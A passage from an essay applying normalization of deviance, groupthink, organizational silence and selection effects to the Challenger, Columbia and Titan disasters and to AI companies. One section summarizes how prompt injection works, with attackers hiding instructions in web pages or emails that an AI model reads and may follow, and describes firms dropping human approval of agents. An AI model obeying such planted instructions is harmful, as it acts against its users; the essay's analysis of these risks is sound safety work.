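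Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a statistical model to the 23 flights with known results. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at about 13% at 31°F, the temperature of *Challenger*'s joints, and about 2% at 60°F. If losing a shuttle costs $2 billion, not counting the crew's lives, cutting the risk by 11 percentage points is worth $220 million. Even a delay of weeks would therefore have been worthwhile.

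The 13% estimate is shaky because no earlier flight had launched below 53°F. In *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*, Michael Lavine (1991) argued that a prediction 22 degrees outside the data depends heavily on the model chosen. His criticism is fair, but it does not help the case for launching, because it applies equally to predicting a safe flight at 31°F from the 24 earlier successes.

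In his appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the time the program ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

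Feynman also objected to the claim that, because erosion had gone only a third of the way through a ring, the seals had a safety margin. The seals were not designed to erode, so erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint. Similarly, a bridge that was not designed to crack has no safety margin when a beam cracks a third of the way through.

### What 24 successes prove

A clean record is evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than it seems. If each flight has the same chance of disaster, *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴.

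| Chance of disaster on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| About 1 in 8.5 (12%) | 5% |

At the usual 95% confidence level, 24 successful flights rule out only failure rates above about 12%, so they hardly distinguish the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 from the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should have ended up 56% confident in the managers' figure. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 would have taken 299 safe flights, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000.

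The calculation also assumes that the flights are alike. If the danger depends on cold, 24 launches in mild weather are only weak evidence that a cold launch is safe. By the same standard, an AI developer's six harmless releases would rule out only disaster rates above 39% per release, even if the models were all alike.

### Near misses that look like successes

Some of those 24 flights should have counted as warnings. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people treat near misses as warnings. The participants, who included students, NASA staff and contractors, read about a manager of an unmanned spacecraft who skipped a review and an investigation of a possible design flaw because time was short.

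The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the mission. In one, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the clean success, and lower after the failure.

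In another of their experiments, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a forecast dust storm. Participants who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive than those who did not, and felt that the risk was lower. This can be rational, since surviving several storms is some evidence that a rover can survive another. But Dillon and Tinsley gave the participants an estimate of the chance of failure, so the earlier successes provided less new evidence than they otherwise would have.

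In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. People who heard that a hurricane had spared a house took fewer precautions, but those who also heard about signs of how close it had come, such as a tree falling nearby, did not become complacent in the same way. NASA's records described the April 1985 flight in both ways. Mulloy regarded the failed first ring as serious, but the rationale for continuing to fly relied on the second ring having worked.

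These were mostly hypothetical choices by people with nothing at stake. They show that a near miss can make people take more risks, but they don't show how large this effect is for a launch team with months to study the damage.

### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* and hit the shuttle's left wing. As *Columbia* was returning on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the damage, and all seven astronauts died. The design rules allowed no debris to strike the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Foam had damaged the heat tiles so often that NASA treated repairing them as maintenance. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, NASA launched another shuttle in November and then *Columbia*.

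A few days after the *Columbia* accident, the shuttle program's manager held up a piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan remarks in *System Effects* that his counterpart in 1986 could have said the same about O-ring erosion. The burden of proof also shifted as it had with *Challenger*. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. The board found that managers expected them to prove first that the foam strike was dangerous, although the pictures might have shown this.

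After *Challenger*, NASA moved managers, redesigned the joint, tracked anomalies in a database and let engineers attend every level of review. But, as Vaughan explains, the Commission had treated the problem mainly as one of individuals and procedures. NASA's new safety office lacked the direct authority the Commission had recommended, and at each center the programs still funded the safety staff who checked them. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid some of the other changes.

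Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* that she worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report, so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation of her theory. The foam record would be similar whoever had written it up, but another investigator might have given more weight to an engineering mistake, since many engineers sincerely doubted that light foam could break the wing's hard edge.

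### Hindsight, and the anomalies that did no harm

Knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable. In an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff (1975), people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34%. Those told that the British had won gave it about 57% after reading the same description. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, they still leaned toward whichever outcome he had told them.

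The Commission may have made the same error. According to Vaughan, 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the Commission took testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. It also searched a large archive by keyword, which separated alarming memos from the reassuring analysis around them. Vaughan reduces the problem by reconstructing each decision from documents written at the time, but she too chose which decisions to study because the shuttle had exploded.

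Some of the case against NASA does not rely on hindsight. Before the April 1985 flight, Thiokol had calculated a maximum O-ring erosion of 0.090 inches, but one ring lost 0.171. Anyone could have asked in June 1985 whether the people who set the limit still understood the joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later put this to Mulloy, who answered that the test pressure explained the difference. He might have been right, but no test had confirmed his explanation for a joint in flight. Writing down a limit in advance is useful because exceeding it shows that the forecast was wrong, even if there has been no accident.

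Selection bias is a more serious problem, because researchers look for normalization of deviance after disasters and find it. Sedlar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 studies of it in high-risk industries and identified recurring themes, including production pressure and a lack of bad consequences. They called the framework they built from these themes preliminary. A review of such studies can describe how normalization happens, but it can't show how often accepting an anomaly ends in disaster, because nobody counts the accepted anomalies that did no harm.

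Many accepted deviations must never have led to disaster. The shuttle had more than 700 parts with the same rating as the booster joints, and NASA accepted anomalies in many of its systems, but only two problems ever destroyed a shuttle. An organization that stopped for every anomaly would never have flown. So a company's acceptance of a deviation is, by itself, poor evidence that disaster is coming.

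One case from NASA's recent Moon program ended well. When an uncrewed Orion capsule returned from the Moon in December 2022, its heat shield had lost charred material in more than 100 places, which NASA had not predicted. NASA investigated for about two years and concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. The capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and come down again. Between the dips, the heating was too gentle to open the pores that let gas escape. Earlier ground tests had missed the problem because they used stronger heating.

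NASA then decided to fly astronauts on the next mission, Artemis II, with the same kind of heat shield, which was already fitted to the capsule, but changed the return path to shorten the dangerous phase. Some outside experts, including former astronaut Charles Camarda, publicly argued that NASA was repeating the mistake it had made with the shuttle. The four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026 and returned safely.

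The safe return does not prove that NASA was right, because even with a 5% chance of losing the crew, they would have come home 19 times out of 20. NASA's work before the flight is better evidence that it handled this anomaly differently from the O-rings. It reproduced the cracking on the ground, explained why earlier tests had missed it, and changed the flight to suit what it had learned. With the O-rings, NASA and Thiokol kept raising the amount of damage they would accept, and neither fully understood how the joint sealed until after the accident. But an organization can also persuade itself that it understands a problem when it does not, and the expensive capsule was already built when NASA chose to keep the shield.

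### Known weaknesses in AI products

In December 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. His main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI model reads. The model may follow them as if they came from its user. The potential harm is much greater when the model can act, for instance by sending messages, running code or deleting files.

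Willison (2025), in a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's central argument that companies treat the output of AI models as reliable although everyone knows it is not. Rehberger argues that because nothing bad usually happens, companies give the models more freedom, stop checking their actions, and mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security. daily.dev's summary of the essay, with the same title, adds that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledge such weaknesses but release the products anyway under competitive pressure.

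If that is right, Vaughan's account only partly describes the sellers' behavior. NASA's engineers had convinced themselves that the seals were safe, but a company that publishes a warning about prompt injection and then ships the product may be knowingly taking a risk, especially if its customers would bear most of the losses. The risk may even be reasonable, since a stolen password does far less harm than the loss of a crew, and a company can learn what to fix from a limited failure.

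Normalization of deviance fits AI developers' customers better. A firm that starts by having an employee approve every action of an AI agent, then drops the approvals after a month without problems, has let a run of good results replace its original standard, probably without formally deciding to accept the risk. NASA wrote down its reasons, which allowed the Rogers Commission to trace them.

A month without incidents is weaker evidence of the agent's security than 24 flights were of the shuttle's safety. If the agent handles 1,000 emails without trouble, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate of ordinary mistakes is below about 0.3% per email. But if one email in a million contains an attack, there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 did, so the agent's resistance to attack has almost certainly not been tested. Unlike the weather at the Challenger launch, an attacker can also wait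 until the firm has removed the approvals.

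## Groupthink, silence and information that does not travel

If a firm stops checking its AI agents after a month without incidents, perhaps nobody doubts the decision. Several engineers doubted the *Challenger* launch, and the shuttle flew anyway. People often blame groupthink when doubts fail to change a decision, but they use the word for at least three different failures.

In groupthink, members of a group suppress their doubts to reach agreement. Structural secrecy keeps doubts that somebody has raised from reaching the people who decide. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) describes a third failure, in which many employees withhold information about problems because they expect that speaking up would be useless or would harm them.

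Anonymous surveys and internal records can help distinguish groupthink, silence and structural secrecy. If staff have persuaded themselves to agree, they should sound as confident in an anonymous survey as in meetings. If they are keeping silent, they should admit doubts in the survey that they don't raise in meetings. If the problem is structural secrecy, emails and test reports should contain doubts that senior people never saw. Boeing showed signs of both silence and structural secrecy, since some staff were afraid to report undue pressure and the 737 MAX's chief engineer did not know how badly a simulator test of MCAS had gone.

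### Janis's theory

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the idea of groupthink in the early 1970s by studying American foreign-policy decisions that had gone badly, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with two he thought had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the full theory of groupthink. Groupthink requires a cohesive group, but cohesion alone is not enough. It becomes likely if the group is also cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a preferred answer, lacks methodical procedures, and consists of people with similar backgrounds and views. Stress increases the risk, especially when members see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's or have lost confidence after recent failures.

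Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink: an illusion of invulnerability, explaining away warnings, belief in the group's own morality, stereotyped views of opponents, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and "mindguards", members who take it on themselves to keep unwelcome information out. The group then considers few options, ignores new information about the risks of its choice, makes little use of experts and does not plan for failure.

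Most committees that make a bad decision will show a few symptoms of groupthink. Janis wrote in 1989 that to diagnose groupthink, an investigator had to find practically all of the symptoms, along with the conditions that produce it and the defects that follow from it.

### A weak experimental record

No study has tested the whole theory of groupthink. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies that tested parts of it. In one of them, from 1977, teams of students played school administrators dealing with an aging teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Some teams were friends and others were strangers. The researcher had trained some leaders to encourage open discussion and others to press for their own solution. Teams with pushy leaders suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but it made no difference whether the members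 were friends.

Later studies also gave little support to the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. One found more self-censorship in groups that were not cohesive, the opposite of what Janis predicted. A pooled analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though large groups held together by personal liking may have made worse decisions. These findings are a serious problem for Janis's theory because he considered cohesion essential.

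The evidence on pushy leaders is more consistent, but Aldag and Fuller doubt that it means much, because a group whose leader discourages exploring alternatives will, almost by definition, explore fewer of them.

Studies of historical cases have reached similar conclusions. Philip Tetlock and colleagues used published accounts of ten government decisions to compare each with an ideal pattern of groupthink. They found that striving for agreement was strongly linked to faulty structures and procedures but only weakly to cohesion. Clark McCauley reanalyzed the cases from which Janis built his theory and concluded that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, members had agreed in public without being convinced in private. Their behavior was closer to keeping silent about doubts than to deceiving themselves.

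Esser thought it too early to reject the theory, partly because experimenters may never have created real cohesion. He has a point, since students who have just been told they are compatible are not much like a president's inner circle. But the cases that support the theory are also flawed, because researchers mostly looked for groupthink in decisions they already knew had failed. Some symptoms, such as confidence in the decision and pressure to agree, are also common in groups that decide well. Aldag later recalled that he and Fuller had written in 1998 that groupthink continued to thrive despite a quarter century "virtually devoid of support".

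### Was Challenger a case of groupthink?

In 1989 Esser and J. L. Lindoerfer tried to measure groupthink in the *Challenger* decision. They searched the Presidential Commission's report for statements relevant to Janis's conditions, symptoms and consequences of groupthink, and found 88. Twice as many supported groupthink as contradicted it, and the balance shifted further toward groupthink in the 24 hours before the launch.

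The count has several weaknesses. Aldag and Fuller point out that Esser and Lindoerfer found no statements about whether the group was cohesive, and that any group converges as it approaches a decision. Esser and Lindoerfer admitted that many of the defects might fit any theory of poor decisions, and they had no successful launch for comparison. They also took the statements from the Commission's report, whose investigators had called only the engineers who opposed the launch, so the ratio partly reflects the choice of witnesses.

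Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* describes two other parallels that social scientists drew. NASA's staff were overconfident because they had never lost a crew in flight, and the engineers who gave the warning came from an outside firm, which exposed them to stereotyping. The stereotyping argument is weak because the managers who overruled the engineers worked for the same firm.

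Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes a meeting very unlike those of the close-knit groups Janis described. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida took part by teleconference, without video, and the argument was heated. NASA's managers criticized the engineers' analysis more harshly than usual, but criticizing an analysis was normal at flight reviews, which NASA had designed to find flaws.

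When Thiokol's staff muted the line to confer, the engineers still objected, but nobody at the other two sites could hear them. The engineers did not know that people at those sites expected NASA to call off the launch. Neither NASA nor Thiokol brought everyone together afterward to compare accounts. Some participants learned what had happened at the other sites only when Vaughan sent them her draft years later.

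Vaughan argues that secrecy of this kind is built into any large organization. People in one department can't see what another is doing, specialists use terms that outsiders misread, and executive summaries leave things out. Requiring people to share more information can make matters worse, because nobody has time to read it all.

Structural secrecy can delay a slowdown even when everyone reasons well. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer starts with a 5% estimate of danger and should slow down above 10%. Two teams each find a danger signal that is 1.8 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Each team knows only its own result, so each estimates the danger at just under 9% and reasonably sees no need to slow down. If the signals were independent, anyone who saw both results would estimate it at almost 15%.

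According to Vaughan, some people on the teleconference also kept to themselves information that might have changed the outcome, either out of deference to authority or because they had not worked on the boosters recently. All but one of the Thiokol engineers left the call expecting more damage to the seals but no catastrophe. The engineer who feared one had said nothing, because NASA's norms limited who could speak at that point in the call.

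The case does show some signs of groupthink. Over the years, the engineers and managers came to share the belief that the erosion was acceptable, which Janis might have called collective rationalization. But Vaughan traces that belief to the routines of engineering work under a tight budget, without appealing to a wish for harmony.

### When speaking up seems pointless

In the best-known early study of silence at work, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed only 40 full-time employees from a range of industries, as summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. Most had kept concerns from their supervisors, on subjects from workflow to ethics. The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. The interviews suggest that silence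 is common in ordinary work, but they can't show how often it hides something dangerous.

Research on the subject has since grown about tenfold. A 2022 review by Morrison covered 158 papers published in leading journals between 2014 and 2021, according to Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*. The review covers informal comments that employees make to superiors in the hope of improving something. It excludes whistleblowing to outsiders, so it is a limited guide to what AI researchers will tell the public.

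An employee may stay silent without any bias, having judged correctly that one more objection will not move a release date. If ten people share a doubt and all reason this way, managers never hear it, although ten objections might have changed their minds.

### Why denial spreads

Janis thought that a desire for agreement led groups to ignore bad news. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) shows how they might do so without any pressure to agree, and without anyone inferring from colleagues' behavior that all is well. In Bénabou's model, everyone on a joint project sees the same news and decides whether to keep working. Each person's result depends partly on her own work and partly on her colleagues'. People care how the project will end, but their expectations also affect how they feel in the meantime. After bad news, each person can accept it and stop, which is the better decision, or preserve hope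 by explaining it away and carrying on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project is worth 10 to each person if the idea is sound and −10 if it is flawed. Everyone starts out 80% confident that it is sound. Each person who works gives up 1 in effort. A person's result depends 20% on her own work and 80% on her colleagues' work. Her feelings about the future result count a quarter as much as the result itself. News then arrives that the idea is flawed. Anyone who denies the news goes back to being 80% confident that the idea is sound.

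| After the bad news | Cost of working | Actual result | Hope or dread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues stop, she accepts the news | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colleagues stop, she denies it | −1 | −2 | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| Colleagues carry on, she accepts the news | 0 | −8 | −2 | −10 |
| Colleagues carry on, she denies it | −1 | −10 | +1.5 | −9.5 |

If her colleagues face the facts, denial gives her 1.9 worth of hope but does her 3 worth of harm, so she faces the facts too. If they carry on, accepting the news means dreading a loss she can't prevent. Denial then improves her feelings by 3.5, which outweighs the harm. The same people with the same news can therefore settle into shared realism or shared denial. They would all be far better off if everyone stopped, but once denial has taken hold, nobody gains by being the first to give it up.

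With these numbers, both patterns can last if the weight on feelings is between about 0.21 and 0.30 times the weight on results. Below that range everyone accepts the news, and above it nobody does. In general, such a range exists when (1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *a*)(−*L*), where *q* is the initial confidence, *H* and *L* are the project's values if sound and if flawed, and *a* is the share of a person's result that depends on her own work. In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 8. The right side is the loss that colleagues in denial inflict on her, so shared denial becomes easier to sustain as each person's result depends more on other people's work.

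Denial is less appealing when people's results depend less on their colleagues' mistakes. An employee whose own work determined 60% of her result would accept bad news even if everyone else denied it, because she would lose 5 by accepting it and 9.5 by denying it. Bénabou therefore expects the worst delusions where people have few ways out because their skills, pensions or reputations depend on the organization. But people can also stay exposed when they have a way out. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold, though they could have done so at almost any time.

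People have less reason to deny bad news when their colleagues' excess optimism benefits them. Suppose the flawed project is still worth 2 to each person if everyone works on it. Bad news is then less frightening when colleagues carry on, and the benefit of denying it falls from about 1.4 to 1.1. Everyone in this example still denies the news, but each person really gains 1 instead of nothing. Bénabou calls this group morale. He suggests that optimism that helps a company get started can become dangerous once it takes on projects with a disastrous downside.

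Worse news can push a group toward realism or toward denial. A bigger possible loss makes a wrong decision more harmful, which favors realism, but it also makes it more painful to know what one's colleagues are risking. In the example, the first effect is stronger. Raising the loss from 10 to 14 cuts the benefit of joining in the denial from 0.5 to 0.3. Bénabou finds that the second effect can be stronger when people's fates are closely tied, so that worse news drives a realistic group into denial.

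In the model, leaders' decisions affect subordinates more than the reverse, so subordinates tend to adopt a leader's realism or denial. The model also explains why an organization might want to protect dissenters in advance, because everyone may prefer to ignore them once the bad news has come.

The evidence for the model comes mostly from individuals. In experiments that Bénabou cites, people who received feedback on their IQ or attractiveness adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. The bias disappeared when researchers assigned the rankings at random, which made them uninformative about the person. Bénabou also cites as support the mortgage bankers who bought homes at the peak of the bubble. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking in a whole firm or market, and the bankers' purchases can't show whether they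 got their optimism from one another.

### What staff at AI companies can say

According to Bénabou, the projects most prone to collective denial involve new and complex technology, usually pay well, and have a small chance of a disaster that staff could not escape by resigning. AI development fits this description. The financial incentives are also strong. At OpenAI, vested equity (shares employees had already earned) was often the vast majority of their pay.

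OpenAI used that equity to discourage criticism. It required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements or lose their vested equity. According to *End of an Era*, an article in the AI newsletter *Obsolete*, the practice dated from at least 2019 and came to light in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, refused to sign and told a Vox reporter about the agreement. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the promise was mutual.

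These agreements gave people who left a financial reason to stay silent, which reduced what the public, and possibly the remaining staff, could learn from them. The agreements are weaker evidence of silence inside the company, because they took effect when people departed. They also do not show that anyone was withholding a particular warning, since a company may want to avoid any kind of bad publicity.

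When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, resigned in October 2024, he told colleagues that the company would not make the right decisions if it succumbed to groupthink. The problem he described was closer to organizational silence. Some colleagues had said they appreciated his willingness to raise concerns, and he thought they were assuming that speaking up had serious consequences that only some people could bear. He believed that people almost always overestimate those consequences. That may be true, but Brundage had been at the company for six years, and a new employee might reasonably expect worse. He also said he was leaving partly because the company constrained what he could publish.

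The event at OpenAI that looks most like groupthink took place in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman. According to Obsolete, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return. They felt threatened, and many were loyal to Altman. But they also had a great deal of money at stake, and at least one signatory had second thoughts after more information came out. That person seems to have lacked facts and may not have been suppressing a doubt.

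In April 2025, a former OpenAI employee described something like structural secrecy. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes this person as saying that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even for people at the company. The former employee said they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. This is one anonymous person's account, but OpenAI confirmed that it had spread its work on catastrophic risks across several teams, and the head of that work had moved to another job weeks earlier without a public announcement.

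OpenAI said that it had consolidated safety governance under one staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and that its practices were still "really rigorous". A single committee might solve the problem of scattered evidence, because its members would see all of it. It might also leave everyone else relying on the committee's summaries, as NASA's top officials relied on summaries.

Classical groupthink describes AI companies in 2026 poorly. Janis expected members of a group to censor themselves and believe that everyone agreed, but many employees signed the July letter on slowing development, and Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. Staff who discuss the worst case so openly also seem unlikely to be collectively denying the danger in general.

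But signing the letter was a fairly low-risk form of dissent, because OpenAI had helped shape it and it didn't object to any particular model. An employee could sign it in July and still say nothing at an August meeting about the next release, where her objection would delay her colleagues' work. We can't tell from public statements whether that happens.

Of the three notions, structural secrecy has the most evidence from AI companies, but that evidence is weak. The best-documented case is the January incident in the transcripts that Anthropic's search missed, and it fits imperfectly because nobody had noticed the problem and raised it. The evidence for organizational silence is OpenAI's exit terms and Brundage's impression of his colleagues, and there is little evidence for groupthink beyond the 2023 letter. Structural secrecy may look more common than it is, because it leaves memos and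 logs that investigators can find later, while a doubt that someone kept to herself usually leaves no record.

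## How hiring and departures select for optimism

Employees who keep their doubts to themselves may eventually leave for other jobs. The organization then becomes more confident on average, even though nobody who stayed has changed their mind. Hiring can have the same effect if worried people don't apply or don't get offers.

The result looks like groupthink even in an anonymous survey, because the people who remain really are confident. Researchers could tell selection from groupthink by following the same employees over time. Groupthink makes individuals more confident, whereas selection raises the average by changing who answers, while each person's answers stay the same.

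### Who joins and who leaves

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organizations attract people who resemble their members, choose the most similar applicants, and lose those who turn out not to fit. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) explains that Schneider thought this cycle made members more and more alike, and that people's attributes were "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". If he was right, rewriting a safety policy may change a company less than hiring different people.

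An early test gave the theory only weak support. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Robert Bretz, Ronald Ash and George Dreher gave people job offers from two organizations and asked them to accept one. The two resulting groups differed in their need for achievement, but not in any other need the researchers measured. Later research has found more direct evidence that members of an organization come to resemble each other. But people with similar personalities can still disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous.

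Suppose that 100 people work on a model. Twenty of them think there is a 17% chance that it is dangerous and the other 80 think there is a 2% chance, so the average is 5%, the starting estimate in the earlier example. If all twenty leave, the average falls to 2%, and the test result in that example would no longer raise the company's estimate above the 10% threshold for slowing down.

If only ten of the twenty leave, the average falls to 3.7%, and the same test result still takes it past 10%. Seventeen would have to leave before the company missed the signal. But companies rarely average their employees' opinions. If the company goes with the majority view, the departures make no difference, because most employees were already at 2%. If one person decides whether a model is safe to release, and she is among the twenty, her resignation alone may be enough for the company to miss the signal.

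### Choosing the plan one overrates

People choose projects as well as employers. Van den Steen's *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) shows that people who choose the option they think most likely to succeed tend to overestimate its chances.

For example, suppose a researcher is comparing five equally good plans for making a powerful model safe, and her estimate of each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. She is as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it, so she isn't biased about any of them. But she picks the plan that her errors favored most, and on average she overrates it by about 1.2 points. With only two plans to choose from, she would overrate her choice by about 0.6 points.

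Someone who knew this would lower her estimate of her favorite option. The people in Van den Steen's model don't, because they start from different beliefs and each trusts her own. Each thinks her choice is at least as good as anyone else's and that the others overrate theirs. They also tend to credit success to their own choice and blame failure on outside causes, so experience may not correct them quickly.

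Self-selection could explain why staff at competing AI companies each believe that theirs is the responsible one. A researcher who thinks Anthropic has the best chance of building AI safely applies to Anthropic, and one who thinks the same of Google DeepMind applies there. Each company then ends up with staff who overrate it, even if money doesn't affect anyone's judgment.

### The unilateralist's curse

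A similar problem arises when several companies can each do something that affects everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if each agent acts on its own judgment, somebody will go ahead more often than is best for everyone, even when all the agents want only the common good.

Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each company estimates that value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. A single company's error exceeds +1, leading it to release the model, about 16% of the time. If five companies make independent estimates, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 58%.

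Companies that go ahead do so in good faith, and on average they estimate the value of the release at about +0.5. The argument also holds without a race, since these companies gain nothing by being first.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the curse to an auction whose winner may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. By the same reasoning, if only one company wants to release a model, the others' restraint is some evidence that it is too optimistic about the release.

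Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position defer somewhat to the group. With the same invented numbers, different decision methods give very different results for a harmful release (worth −1) and a beneficial one (worth +1).

| How the release is decided | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One company decides alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five companies can go ahead | 58% | Over 99.9% |
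| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |
| The five go by the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Deciding by the average estimate is correct about 99% of the time for both harmful and beneficial releases. If the five companies can't share their estimates, each could leave a safety margin and go ahead only when its own estimate is above about +0.8, which would bring the chance of a harmful release back down to 16%. Requiring all five to agree would prevent nearly every harmful release, but it would also block more than half of the beneficial ones.

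An online critic argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that acting without permission has usually turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede history does not clearly support their principle. The table partly supports the critic, since a beneficial release almost always happens when any company can go ahead. The case for deferring to others is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. History may be a poor guide to such cases, because people could abandon most unwise inventions after trying them.

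The 58% figure also depends on the companies making independent errors. They read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so their errors probably overlap, and the true figure would lie somewhere between 16% and 58%.

Staff moves between companies could make the curse worse. If worried researchers gather at one company and unworried ones at another, the companies' estimates spread further apart, and the most optimistic company becomes more optimistic even though the average researcher does not. If the standard deviation of the estimates rises from 1 to 1.5, the chance that at least one of five companies goes ahead rises from 58% to 77%.

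### The Titan submersible

The company OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. The submersible imploded on June 18, 2023, killing the chief executive, Stockton Rush, and four passengers. Two years later, Coast Guard investigators published their findings and made 17 safety recommendations, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025).

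David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected *Titan* in January 2018 and criticized the lack of testing of its carbon-fiber hull. The company fired him and later sued him. Tony Nissen, the engineering director, testified that he lost his job in 2019 after refusing to let *Titan* go to the *Titanic*. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate's leaders intimidated employees who raised concerns and sued a whistleblower to silence him, according to DredgeWire's *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings* (2025).

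OceanGate had become more confident in *Titan* without persuading its critics. Rush remained, and he had designed and piloted the vessel, so the person most attached to it was also the one judging its safety. He died in it, which suggests that he believed it was safe.

But selection explains only part of what went wrong. Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, reports that Rush ignored repeated warnings that the submersible was dangerous. A chief executive can overrule warnings even when the staff aren't optimists. The firings also probably taught other employees to keep quiet (organizational silence). The Coast Guard's investigators blamed Rush for skirting regulations as well as for misjudging the danger. They thought he would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived, Michigan Public reported.

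### Resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI far more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and went on to do similar work at Anthropic. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that others had also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that April, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the long-term dangers of AI and that only about 16 remained by August. He thought those who left were "individually giving up", though he could not speak for all of them. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

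OpenAI grew from about 770 employees to about 1,700 in the year after November 2023. More than 900 new employees could change the average opinion at the company much more than fourteen departures could. Whether they did depends on what the recruits thought about the danger, which is much harder to observe than a public resignation.

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026. In his resignation letter, republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he warned that "the world is in peril" from several crises at once. He praised his colleagues' integrity but wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He had described those pressures in internal documents, which confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing. According to CNN (2026), Anthropic said it was grateful for his work, and that he had been neither its head of safety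 nor in charge of its broader safeguards. Sharma also wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at the company and hoped to study poetry, so his departure is weak evidence that Anthropic drives out worried people.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

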